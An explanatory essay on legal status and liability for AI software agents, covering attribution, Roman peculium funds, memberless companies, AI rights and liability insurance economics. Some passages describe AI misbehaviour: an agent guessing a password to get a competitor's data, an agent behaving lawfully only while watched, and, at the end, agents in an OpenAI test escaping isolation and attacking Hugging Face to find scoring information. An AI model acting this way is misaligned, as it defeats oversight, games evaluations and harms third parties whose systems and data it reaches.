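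For purchases that happen anyway, Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from what one could reasonably expect. A ticket at ten times her limit would be a strong case. If the rule applies even when the airline saw an ordinary order, the airline bears a loss it could not have prevented. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders at the Institute's webinar in June 2025. One answer is to let the airline claim against the assistant's supplier, who is better able to prevent such errors. The rules have a chapter on suppliers' liability to third parties. But Tang also thought some of the liability rules might burden suppliers too much, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission likewise cautioned that some provisions may go too far and discourage innovation.

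Tang also questioned whether the Institute had really treated assistants as tools, since parts of the rules resemble the law on representatives. The clearest example is Article 22, where a limit on what an assistant can do in the consumer's name works much like a limit on a representative's authority.

Comparing a software agent to a human representative also raises the question of loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of an agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. A human representative who did this would breach a duty of loyalty to the buyer, but a program cannot owe that duty, so someone else must. The Institute's rules address conflicts of interest in the part on suppliers, and also require suppliers to warn consumers about trading partners they know to be problematic.

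### Are these rules in force anywhere in Europe?

No European state is known to have enacted either the Model Law or the European Law Institute's text. The UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law to all states in December 2024, but it binds nobody until a legislature adopts it. The European Law Institute has no power to legislate.

Adoption may be slow. A 2005 UN convention already recognises contracts made through automated systems, but UNCITRAL's September overview (2026) lists neither Estonia nor Germany as a party. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a new model law is meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's more recent texts. Two Commonwealth countries, Cyprus and Malta, are also in the EU.

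Businesses can set their own rules by contract without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms that parties could adopt, in a project due to end in March 2027, according to the Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. An airline and a booking platform could use such terms to settle in advance what happens to an order above a traveller's limit.

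### Does the agent need money or legal personality?

UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality", but the Model Law gives their output legal effect by attributing it to a person.

A representative does not need money to make a contract, because the rights and duties go to the person represented. A bankrupt employee can buy a fleet of lorries for her employer, who then owns the lorries and owes the price. A representative also does not need full legal capacity. In Germany, a 12-year-old can make a binding contract for an adult even if he would need his parents' consent to make the same contract for himself.

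A program fits the legal concept of a representative less well than a child does, because a child is a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a language model does not formally qualify under common-law rules, since it has no legal personality and cannot consent to act for anyone. Consent is less of a problem in Germany, where a person can grant authority without the representative's agreement, but the civil code still presupposes that the representative has some legal capacity. A court could apply the rules to programs by analogy, or parliament could give programs the single power to make contracts for their users. The latter would be close to the partial legal capacity that the legal theorist Gunther Teubner has proposed, and far more limited than full personality.

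If the agent exceeds its authority and the contract does not bind the traveller, the airline may be left with an empty seat and nobody to claim against. Under German law, a human representative who acts without authority generally owes the other side compensation, but a program has no money to pay it. One remedy would be to give the agent a fund. Parliament could also make the traveller compensate the airline for relying on the order, as German law already requires when someone cancels a contract for mistake.

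## What forms of legal status could a software agent have?

A legislature could give a software agent a legal status between that of a tool and that of a full legal person. It could give the agent duties but no rights, set money aside for its dealings, let it make contracts for its user, or let it own property. One American law professor argues that software can already get most of the powers of a legal person by controlling an ordinary company.

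In Europe, parliaments decide what legal status software agents can have. Novelli, Floridi and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Legal Persons*, conclude from past cases that courts are unlikely to make an AI system a legal person without a statute. Some scholars think judges could do it, but AI systems would first have to gain acceptance through long participation in social and digital institutions.

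A parliament's theory of legal personality partly determines how many options it sees. Under what Novelli and colleagues call "singularist" theories, an entity either has personality or lacks it. They contrast these with "clustered" theories, such as Kurki's. Only a clustered theory leaves much room for intermediate forms of status.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, which also takes the clustered approach, adds the question of how people can identify an AI system. This is difficult because the traveller's booking agent may run on the same model as a million others, start a fresh copy for every task and behave differently after an update. A statute that lets people sue "the agent" has to specify whether that means the model, the running copy or the user's account. A company does not have this problem because it keeps the same entry in a register however often its staff change.

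### Duties without rights

The smallest change would be to give the agent only legal duties. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies should design agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to, at least where the stakes are high, as in government.

One proposal would make software agents "legal actors", which would owe duties without being legal persons. At present the law puts duties on persons, so an agent cannot break it. Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to get a competitor's customer list, and the agent guesses a password to do so. A human assistant who did this would commit a crime, but the agent breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI compares telling an AI system to follow the law with telling a cow to follow it. If agents were legal actors, a court could find that the agent itself had acted illegally,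 and a government department could refuse to use agents that act illegally in tests.

The agent would have no money for damages, so its user and provider would remain liable under the ordinary rules. But the status could help a victim indirectly. In Estonia, an employer is liable for a worker's act only if the act was itself wrongful, and a program without duties cannot act wrongfully in the legal sense. A firm that replaced a clerk with an agent could therefore argue that it is not liable for the agent's acts. Giving agents duties would remove this argument, although parliament would still have to extend the rule on employees to programs.

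*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a European parallel in Spanish entities that have no legal personality. Under Spanish tax law, for example, an estate can count as a taxpayer before the heirs have accepted it. The parallel shows that an entity can have legal duties without legal personality, but not how a software agent could pay compensation. An estate contains assets from which the tax can be paid, and a human deals with the tax office for it.

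Hernandez Delgado's main objection is technical. A legal duty does not ensure that a program will obey it, and developers cannot yet be sure that training will either. An agent might comply during testing and break the law once people stop watching.

### A fund modelled on the Roman peculium

Pagallo's preferred model sets aside money for the agent's dealings but gives the agent no rights or duties in its own name. He bases the model on the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave could use to do business.

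Suppose a master gave a slave a fund of cash and stock to trade with, and the slave bought wool on credit. The wool merchant could sue the master, but normally only for the value of the fund, minus whatever the slave owed the master. The master could not cheat the merchant by emptying the fund, because the court counted anything he had withdrawn in bad faith as part of it.

A modern version might let the traveller put €500 into a fund for her booking agent. If the agent bought the €5,000 ticket, the airline could claim no more than €500 from her. The fund would belong to her, so the agent would not need to own anything. A register could let the airline check the fund's balance before the sale.

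A €500 prepaid card gives a traveller much the same protection without any new law, since a €5,000 payment would fail. The fund would matter mainly when an agent takes on debts that fall due later, such as a hotel's cancellation fee or an order with 30 days to pay. Businesses buy on credit far more often than travellers do, so the fund would be more useful to them.

Roman law also made a master who put a slave in charge of a shop liable for all the shop's debts, whatever the fund was worth. A company that lets an agent run its online store seems to be in a very similar position, so copying the Roman rules faithfully would not limit its liability.

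The main objection is that the *peculium* dealt with business debts. If a slave stole or damaged something, the victim had a different claim, and the master could pay or hand over the slave. Handing over a copy of a booking program would not help the guesthouse whose system it had overloaded. A legislature could extend the fund to accidents, but the guesthouse, unlike the wool merchant, never chose to deal with the agent and had no chance to check the fund beforehand.

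### Partial legal capacity

Partial legal capacity, which German lawyers call *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, would give the agent a legal power of its own. The Oxford Faculty of Law gives the example of a company that has not yet been registered. It can hire staff and make sales contracts to the extent needed for its formation, but it cannot do anything that legally requires registration. Similarly, an unborn child in Germany can become an heir if it is later born alive.

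Partial legal capacity gives a software agent only the rights and duties that lawmakers have a reason to add. Full personality gives it every right and duty from the start, so lawmakers would have to justify each one they remove, such as a booking agent's right to marry or inherit.

Gunther Teubner would also give software agents the power to represent their users. He thinks full legal personality goes too far for today's agents, because they handle other people's business and have none of their own. An agent's order would bind its user if the agent stayed within its authority. If the agent broke the user's contract, the user would be liable as if a human helper had broken it. If nobody can tell which program in a network failed, Teubner proposes pooling the risk among the people involved.

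A court could then apply the rules on representatives directly to the case of the €5,000 ticket, instead of by analogy. Estonia's robot-agent would have had this kind of status.

For ordinary orders, the new power would usually lead to the same result that courts can already reach. It would most help a user whose agent exceeded its authority, at the airline's expense.

Partial capacity can also expand. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the flat owners in a building had legal capacity as a group when they dealt with outsiders in managing the building. A 2020 statutory reform gave the group a general power to acquire rights, take on debts, sue and be sued. This was sensible for flat owners, who have to pay the group's bills. But it gives some support to the Catholic bishops' worry that a status could spread beyond its original purpose, since a later parliament can add powers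 even to a closed list.

### A company with no humans in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that software needs no new status in the United States. His argument relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, a very flexible American form of business. Its owners, called members, can arrange almost everything in a private contract known as the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

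1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives it an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company the computers that run the program and any rights in the software.
4. The founder leaves.

The company remains but has no members, and an agreement turns the program's output into the company's decisions. The company, not the software, is the legal person, but no human has the right to overrule the software from inside the company. The company can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The program can be simple, like the cloud computing broker that Bayern gives as an example. But it needs a way to get a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses it. The founder could pay a lawyer in advance to respond to claims.

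The second step works because a contract can refer to something outside itself. A loan agreement can base its interest rate on a figure that a central bank publishes each month, and an operating agreement can refer to a program's output in the same way.

The last step is the doubtful one. Matt Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, points out that New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another provision lets a company go without members for 180 days or another period set in its operating agreement. A judge could well answer that this provision gives people time to find a new member and does not let a company go without one forever. In an earlier article, Bayern and his co-authors acknowledged that this use of transitional rules makes an arrangement permanent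 when lawmakers meant it to be temporary.

Bayern suggests several ways to proceed if a judge won't accept an LLC without members. The founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then leave both, so that each still has a member. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members and require 990 of them to approve any change. If 20 of them agreed beforehand to vote against everything, no change could pass, because at most 980 could vote in favour. Only one American state has to accept such a company, because the others leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

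He describes what the statutes allow and does not argue that it would be good. Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, thinks that human survival may depend on rejecting the idea. LoPucki expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to punish is an advantage. Victims of ordinary accidents might also not be fully compensated, because the company has only the money its founder left in it and what the program has earned since. If that runs out, nobody has to add more.

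### Does European company law block the shell?

In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern, Burri and colleagues tested the idea against German, Swiss and UK law and found no European legal form as flexible as the American LLC.

Germany's usual limited company, the GmbH, needs at least one founder but can later lose its only member, for instance if the member dies and leaves the shares to the company. German lawyers have argued about such companies since 1915. A few think a GmbH can last indefinitely without members, but the prevailing view allows this only for a transitional period before dissolution, partly because nobody is left to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues observe that a program could now make them, which weakens this objection. Another obstacle remains, because by statute only humans can be directors of a GmbH.

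**United Kingdom.** A British company needs at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership needs no directors, only two members, and both can be companies. The members could agree that the partnership will do what a program decides. If both members left at the same moment, no rule would end the partnership automatically. But a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and since nobody could sign its accounts, the registrar would eventually strike it off. Keeping two companies as members is more stable, but if they are British, each has a human director, so humans are still indirectly involved.

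A Swiss foundation could suit a software agent because it never has members, but its board must consist of humans and a public authority supervises it permanently. Its purpose can be eccentric, such as running an online archive forever without staff, but probably has to benefit somebody other than the program.

Estonia likewise normally requires humans on a company's management board. In March 2026 the European Commission proposed a similar rule for the EU Inc., a company form for the whole Union that founders could register online within 48 hours for at most €100. Its directors would have to be natural persons, at least one of them resident in the EU. It would also need at least one shareholder, according to the law firm De Brauw (2026). National governments adopted their negotiating position on 23 October, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026). The text can still change.

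Under these rules, a program cannot control a company alone, but a human director can still sign whatever it decides. In Swiss law, directors who properly delegate work to human managers are liable only for choosing, instructing or supervising them badly. Courts might refuse to extend this protection to directors who delegate to software, and might hold them liable for its decisions as if they had made them. This risk is one deterrent, but a shareholder who wants a passive director could offset it by promising to cover the cost of any liability.

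Under the EU Inc. proposal, directors must act with reasonable care, skill and diligence, and may delegate their powers to "individuals", a word that seems to exclude programs. But directors owe this duty to the company, so the guesthouse could not simply rely on it. Since an EU Inc. needs no minimum capital, the guesthouse might also find that the director was careless and the company has no assets.

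A founder could also form the company elsewhere and do business in Europe. EU countries generally have to recognise companies from other EU countries, so a single member state with lax rules might be enough. Germany also has to recognise American companies under a 1954 treaty. It is uncertain whether the treaty would cover an LLC without members. Bayern and colleagues expect challenges, because countries recognise each other's companies on the assumption that they know what those companies are for.

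### Argentina's bill and the American bans

Argentina's government wants to legislate for the kind of entity that Bayern found was possible under existing statutes. President Javier Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, announced a "non-human corporation" in the *Financial Times* on 4 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. AI agents or robots would run it, and human shareholders would be optional. The bill would replace company legislation in force since 1972.

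By early July the bill was before Congress. It would let AI-run companies sign contracts and hold assets, but The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) found that a human would still have to answer for their debts. This makes the plan much better for creditors and much less radical than Milei described.

The Presidencia de la Nación, the president's office, defends legal personality on the practical grounds that it lets an organisation have its own net worth and puts all the legal relationships from its business in one place. Having those relationships in one place would help even a victim, who would know whom to sue, but the separate net worth depends on somebody putting money in.

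The American states of Idaho and Utah passed laws in 2022 and 2024, respectively, against granting legal personality to AI or animals. Neither law clearly stops a program from running a company, because the legal person is then the company. A legislature that wants to prevent Bayern's result therefore has to change its company law, for example by requiring a human director.

### Property, contracts and the right to sue

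The most generous option would let the agent hold rights for its own benefit. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They propose this to prevent conflict between humans and future AI systems that are as capable as people and have goals people do not share. Their reasoning has little to do with compensating victims.

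They model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In a simple version with invented numbers, each side gets 3 points if both keep the peace and 1 point if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking always earns more points, 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against an aggressive one. So both attack and get 1 point each, although peace would have given them 3.

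Contracts can change this because trade continues over time. Suppose people buy a little work from the AI system every week, and each side gains 0.1 points per deal. Attacking a peaceful opponent still brings 1 extra point, but it ends the trade. Once both sides expect more than ten further deals, peace is worth more to each, as long as each trusts the other to keep it. Property rights let the AI system keep what it earns, and the right to sue protects those earnings. Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to suffer needless harm, such as some animals have, would achieve little on its own, because it gives neither side a way to gain from the other.

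Their own summary for the Institute for Law & AI compares these rights with those of companies and states, which are also powerful, nonhuman entities that pursue goals. The comparison with trading states also suggests a weakness in the argument, because trade keeps the peace only while each side has something the other wants. If AI systems come to do nearly everything more cheaply than people, they may want little from people, and by then they could have grown rich under the law's protection.

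This option is attractive for liability because an agent with property could pay for the damage it causes. But a booking agent earns nothing for itself today, so its user or provider would still have to supply the money.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026) rejects the comparison between AI systems and companies because living people make up at least part of a company, whereas an AI system consists of processed material that people have written and made. But a Swiss foundation has no members and owns a bank account, so this difference is not a good reason to deny that an AI system could own one too. The difference matters more when asking which further rights would follow.

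Germany's constitution gives legal persons those basic rights that suit their nature. Bayern and colleagues describe three ways in which a constitutional court might treat an organisation run by software alone. It could grant the organisation the same rights as any other company. It could deny it those rights, on the view that companies have them only because humans act through them. Or it could protect the organisation's property but not other interests, such as its freedom to influence voters. A parliament that gave software agents property and contract rights could not be sure which approach a court would take.

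Novelli and colleagues expect near-term developments in AI systems and agents to occur over the next 5 to 20 years, so lawmakers have time to try more limited forms of legal status before deciding on this one.

### The options compared

| Status | Powers the agent gets | Who stands behind it | Where the money comes from | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties without rights | None; it can only break the law | User and provider, under ordinary rules | User and provider | A duty does not make a program obey |
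| Fund on the Roman model | Its dealings can use up the fund, which it does not own | The user, normally up to the value of the fund | The user | Suits business debts, not accidents |
| Partial legal capacity | Making contracts for its user | The user | The user | Adds little to what courts can already do |
| Company without members | Control of a company that can own, contract, sue and be sued | Nobody; in most of Europe, a human director | The founder's contribution and the company's earnings | Nobody has to pay once the company is empty |
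| Full private-law rights | Owning, contracting and suing for its own benefit | Nobody | Its own earnings | It has no earnings today, and further rights may follow |

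## Would a legal status help or harm victims?

A legal status for software agents would harm victims if it put less money at risk than deployers and providers stand to lose today. It could help victims if the agent's money were added to what people and companies already owe. Critics of electronic personality warned that robots would shield their makers from liability. Economists had studied the same problem for decades in people and companies that cause more damage than they can pay for, and their models can be used to estimate how much a shield would matter.

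### Defendants who cannot pay

A defendant is "judgment proof" if they cannot pay the damages a court orders. The economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person can lose only $30,000. People in this position take too little care and take up risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the damage.

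Suppose a greenhouse company uses a software agent to control its water pumps. A mistake could flood the neighbouring businesses and cause €10 million of damage. The company can install an independent shut-off system for €60,000 a year, which would cut the yearly chance of a flood from 2% to 1%. If the company is strictly liable and cares only about its average costs, it will choose the precautions that minimise

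x + p(x) · min(H, A)

Here x is the cost of the precautions, p(x) is the chance of harm once they are in place, H is the harm, and A is the assets at risk. The formula uses min(H, A), the smaller of H and A, because nobody can lose more than they have. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, uses the same formula with different letters.

If the company has at least €10 million and is fully liable, the shut-off is worth buying. It lowers the company's expected yearly cost from €200,000 (2% of €10 million) to €160,000 (€60,000 plus 1% of €10 million).

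Now suppose parliament makes the agent liable in the company's place, and the company puts €1 million into a fund for it. With the shut-off, the expected cost is €70,000 a year, made up of €60,000 for the shut-off and €10,000 in expected payouts from the fund. Without it, expected payouts rise to €20,000, but the company saves €50,000 a year overall. Its neighbours face twice the risk of a flood and can recover at most a tenth of their losses.

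A somewhat larger fund would not change the decision. The shut-off reduces the company's expected payment by 1% of the fund, so the fund must reach €6 million before the saving covers the €60,000 cost.

The small fund also distorts the decision whether to use the agent at all. If the agent saves the company €50,000 a year in wages and exposes it to an expected cost of only €20,000, the company gains by using it. But even with the shut-off, the precaution and the expected damage together cost €160,000, so people as a whole would be better off on average if the company kept its human staff.

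Shavell found that low assets do less to weaken care under fault liability, because a careful defendant owes nothing. If a court would consider the company careless without the shut-off, buying it removes the whole risk of liability, and a €3 million fund is enough to make the purchase worthwhile. This rule makes the neighbours safer, but they receive nothing if a careful company floods them anyway.

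Kovac (2021) warns that even without a legal status for agents, the people and companies now working with AI may be unable to pay damages, which could undermine both deterrence and compensation. A start-up with €200,000 in the bank has even less to lose than the agent with its €1 million fund, so a compulsory fund would leave the start-up's victims better off. Replacing the deployer's liability with the agent's harms victims most when the deployer is rich.

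Parliament could require a fund of €6 million or more, but this would keep out small companies that could easily pay for the average damage they cause. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000 because accidents are rare. He concludes that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm.

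### What compulsory insurance changes

A company that could not pay for the worst damage itself can insure against it for a premium based on the average damage. However, a company with few assets has little reason to buy insurance. If the greenhouse company has only €1 million at risk, full cover might cost it €200,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of €20,000. The other €180,000 would pay for damage that its neighbours would otherwise bear. This is why legislatures make liability insurance compulsory for some activities.

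Suppose the law requires €10 million of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. If the insurer can check whether the company has a shut-off, it charges €100,000 with one and €200,000 without. The company therefore spends €60,000 on a shut-off to save €100,000 in premiums. The neighbours are safer and will receive full compensation, and a company that gains only €50,000 from the agent will stop using it.

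This fails when premiums do not reflect the risk. If the insurer can't tell whether an agent has a shut-off, it has to charge every company the same, so installing one doesn't lower a company's premium. Companies leave it out, and the insurer, expecting this, charges them all €200,000. Victims still receive compensation, but more people are harmed than if companies had installed the shut-off.

Compulsory insurance can even make a company less careful than having no insurance. A company with €8 million of its own at risk would buy the shut-off, because doing so lowers its expected cost from €160,000 to €140,000. With full cover at a flat premium, it has no financial reason to buy it. Shavell therefore thinks that a minimum asset requirement can work better than compulsory insurance if insurers cannot observe care.

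Insurers often deal with this by making customers bear the first part of a loss. In the greenhouse example, that part would have to be €6 million, which defeats the purpose of insuring small companies. The amount of cover matters too. If the cover and the company's own assets at risk total less than €6 million, the shut-off is not worth buying even when the insurer sets the premium perfectly.

A shared compensation fund has the same weakness as a flat premium. If 1,000 deployers contributed equally to one fund, the shut-off would reduce the fund's expected payments by €100,000 a year, but the company that bought it would save only about €100 a year in contributions. The European Parliament's 2017 list of options included shared funds but did not settle whether riskier robots would require higher contributions.

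Separate funds avoid this but tie up a lot of money. If each of the 1,000 deployers had to set aside €10 million, the total would be €10 billion, while the expected damage with shut-offs installed would be €100 million a year. Insurers need much less capital because accidents rarely happen to all their customers at once. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, argues in *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018) that compulsory insurance would be more efficient than a fund for each robot.

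### What motor insurance shows

The rules for cars are the best precedent for compensating victims. EU law requires cars to be insured, lets an injured person claim directly against the insurer, and requires every member state to have a body that compensates victims of uninsured and unidentified vehicles. Some American states had similar back-up funds when Shavell wrote in 1986, and in New Jersey the motor insurers paid into the fund. These systems provide someone who can pay in nearly every case, without making the car a legal person.

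The evidence on care is less encouraging. In a 2004 study that Shavell cites, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states between 1970 and 1998, when many were making car insurance compulsory, and found that wider insurance led to more road deaths. This fits the model, because insurers in those years knew a driver's age and past claims but could not see whether the driver was paying attention.

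Software agents might be easier to monitor than drivers were. They can record every step, and an insurer could ask for the record or test the agent before setting a premium. So far, however, insurers have had difficulty making good use of such information.

### One defendant and a protected fund

The calculations so far assume that victims can find the right defendant and prove their case. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish two ways liability can fall short. The defendant may lack the money, which caps the payment, or may escape liability altogether in some share of cases.

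A company also has less reason to take care if it may escape liability. Suppose the greenhouse company has plenty of money, but its neighbours have only an even chance of proving that it is liable, because the company blames the agent's provider and the provider blames the maker of the pumps. The company then expects to pay €5 million on average after a flood. The shut-off would save it €50,000 a year, which is less than the shut-off costs, so the company takes no more care than one with too little money.

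An agent with its own fund would give victims one obvious defendant. Wagner opposes electronic personality in general but accepts this argument for machines that users put together themselves. If the hardware comes from one company and the software from another, victims should not have to work out which part failed. They could claim against the robot, and its insurer would then pursue whoever was responsible. Wagner calls this a "one-stop-shop" and thinks it would be useful only if such machines became common.

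He was thinking mainly of cars and other devices that manufacturers sell as closed products. Software agents in 2026 are often closer to his exception, because one company trains the model, another builds the agent, and the deployer connects it to tools from several other companies. The Product Liability Directive partly solves this problem by making any liable manufacturer owe the full amount, but it does not cover the neighbours' business property.

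A separate fund can also protect victims if the deployer goes bankrupt. Suppose the greenhouse company has €1 million left and owes €10 million each to its suppliers and its neighbours. If all creditors rank equally, the neighbours get €500,000. If the company had put the €1 million into a fund reserved for accidents, the neighbours would get all of it.

The fund's protection for victims depends on who else may claim against it. If the agent also uses the money to do business, its trading partners could empty the fund before an accident happens. Parliament would have to reserve some of the money for accident victims or give their claims priority.

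Personality is one way to set up these arrangements, but compulsory insurance with a direct claim against the insurer achieves the same. The victim has a single party to claim from, and the deployer's other creditors do not share in the payment. Compensation is also cheaper to deliver when nobody has to argue about who the defendant is. (Lawsuits are an expensive way to move money. Shavell quotes a 2002 estimate that American victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out.)

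### Does the agent pay as well as its deployer, or instead?

Suppose again that the neighbours have an even chance of winning against the greenhouse company, which can pay in full, and that they can always collect from the agent's fund. The table compares three rules.

| Who is liable | Average payment after a €10 million flood | Yearly saving from the shut-off | Is the shut-off worth €60,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
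| The company | €5 million | €50,000 | No |
| The agent, with a €3 million fund | €3 million | €30,000 | No |
| Both | €6.5 million | €65,000 | Yes |

Under the third rule, the neighbours first collect €3 million from the fund and then have an even chance of getting the other €7 million from the company. They receive more than under either of the other rules, and the company has a reason to prevent the flood. A fund that replaced the company's liability would have to be twice as large before the shut-off paid for itself.

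The figures depend on the assumed chance of winning. If the neighbours were certain to win against the company, the fund would add nothing unless the company went bankrupt. If they had almost no chance, even a fund that replaced the company's liability would leave them better off. A legislature that wants to replace human liability therefore needs evidence that claims against humans and companies usually fail. It does not need such evidence to add the agent's liability to existing liability, because victims keep every claim they have now.

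Wagner shares the critics' worry that robots would replace manufacturers and users as defendants, and argues that shifting the risk to victims "would destroy any incentives to take care". The numbers support his argument when the fund is small, but "any" is too strong, because the greenhouse company, with only €1 million to lose, would still take a precaution that cost less than €10,000 and halved the risk.

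Compulsory insurance for the agent would not fully answer Wagner's objection, because manufacturers and users would still not have to pay for damage above the insured amount. He accepts that there may be reasons to limit their liability, but thinks legislators should openly debate and enact such a limit rather than introduce it indirectly by creating a new kind of legal person. This is good advice, because members of a parliament can more easily judge a proposal to cap compensation at €1 million than one to make robots legal persons.

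It also matters who pays into the fund. The deployer in the greenhouse example could reduce the risk, but with many closed products only the provider can, because it controls the software in every copy. Wagner calls the manufacturer the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost. If deployers paid for the fund and providers owed nothing, providers would have little financial reason to fix a dangerous fault, at least until customers noticed and went elsewhere.

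The Product Liability Directive already prevents member states from making an agent liable for a consumer's injuries instead of its manufacturer. They could still make the agent liable in place of a deployer who would be liable under national law, or in place of the provider for losses the directive doesn't cover.

A legislature can also give victims a solvent defendant without creating a new legal person. *Liability for robots II* (2022), an economic study, mentions a rule that Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier proposed in 2005, under which the manufacturer pays if a user who caused harm is insolvent. This would give providers a reason to care who uses their agents and how much those users can pay. Like a fund, the rule increases what victims can collect, and the extra money comes from a company that can often make the agent safer.

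### Can deployers buy the insurance?

Until recently, many businesses had cover for AI accidents without asking for it, because their ordinary liability policies did not mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI". According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), insurers are now ending this cover, much as they did for computer break-ins some 20 years ago, when they excluded the risk from ordinary policies and began to sell separate ones.

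In January 2026, the American organisation ISO, which drafts standard policy wording, gave insurers optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injuries, property damage, and what insurers call personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Two narrower ones exclude only some of these losses. By July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, according to a lawyer cited in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). But nobody would know how widely the exclusions applied until businesses renewed their policies.

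The broadest exclusion applies to any such damage "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons expects disputes about what it covers. If a hotel's software agent orders the wrong cleaning product and it burns a guest, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI, while the hotel could blame the cleaner who failed to read the label.

An exclusion can make a company judgment proof. A greenhouse company with €1 million of its own and a €10 million policy can pay for the flood. If the policy excludes AI at the next renewal, its neighbours can recover only the company's own €1 million, the same amount as in the agent's fund. They lose that protection under present law, even though the agent has no legal status. These exclusion forms are American, however, and there is less evidence of what European insurers are doing. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed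 as AI Liability Claims Surge* lists AXA XL, Hiscox and Beazley among the insurers that are clarifying what their policies cover.

Businesses say they want the cover. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries, including France and Germany. More than 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. However, respondents did not have to buy anything, and 10% more may be far below the real price. Demand was particularly strong among medium and large companies. Shavell's model predicts this because small companies have less to protect, but large companies may also use more AI.

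In the same survey, companies with high exposure and severe past failures were keener to buy insurance, so an insurer that charges everyone the same may attract the worst risks. Jia and colleagues also found that insurers have difficulty verifying how risky a company's AI is and how well the company manages it. In the greenhouse example, the insurer cannot tell whether there is a shut-off. They expect insurers to offer only low coverage limits at first, as they did with early cyber insurance. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* attributes the difficulty of pricing to a lack of independent testing, which leaves insurers "pricing uncertainty instead of risk".

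Some newer products try to solve this by monitoring the AI. Armilla, which began selling cover in 2025, requires ongoing assessments of a model's quality. The start-up Harbor wants to monitor every agent that a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor's plan comes closest to the insurer in Shavell's model that can observe care. But Harbor has raised only $10 million, about the cost of one greenhouse flood, so it would need larger insurers behind it to cover many accidents of that size. Munich Re's aiSure, by contrast, is a warranty for companies that develop or use AI systems, and may not help strangers whom those systems harm.

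Even good monitoring would not remove the risk of many accidents happening at once. In an ordinary year, an insurer with 1,000 customers like the greenhouse company might pay for ten floods. If all of them use the same model and a faulty update affects every pump on the same night, the insurer owes €10 billion. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies dependence on a few model providers as such a risk. A report by AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, described a scenario with about $100 billion in direct losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The scenario was not a forecast, and one of the report's authors works for the insurance broker Aon, but the reasoning about shared faults is sound.

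If a parliament required €10 million of cover today, many deployers might therefore be unable to buy it at a reasonable price, and compulsory insurance would amount to a ban for them. GovAI thinks that insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates on data, standards and monitoring. For catastrophes, it suggests that AI developers could insure one another, or that governments could promise to pay for losses above a certain level, as some did for terrorism after 2001. Such a promise would protect victims, but unless the state charged riskier developers more for it, taxpayers would pay for losses that developers could have prevented.

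## What rules do today's AI agents need if they are not legal persons?

A duty to insure must fall on somebody. People who favour a legal status for software agents can argue that nobody suitable exists in the hardest cases: the victim cannot find the agent's user, the agent did something nobody asked for, many agents caused the damage together, or nobody runs the agent any more. Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 are some evidence against this, because in both a company could answer for what the agents had done.

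### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the independent AI evaluator METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They seemed to be looking mainly for information on how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Hugging Face found that the agents reached five customer datasets.

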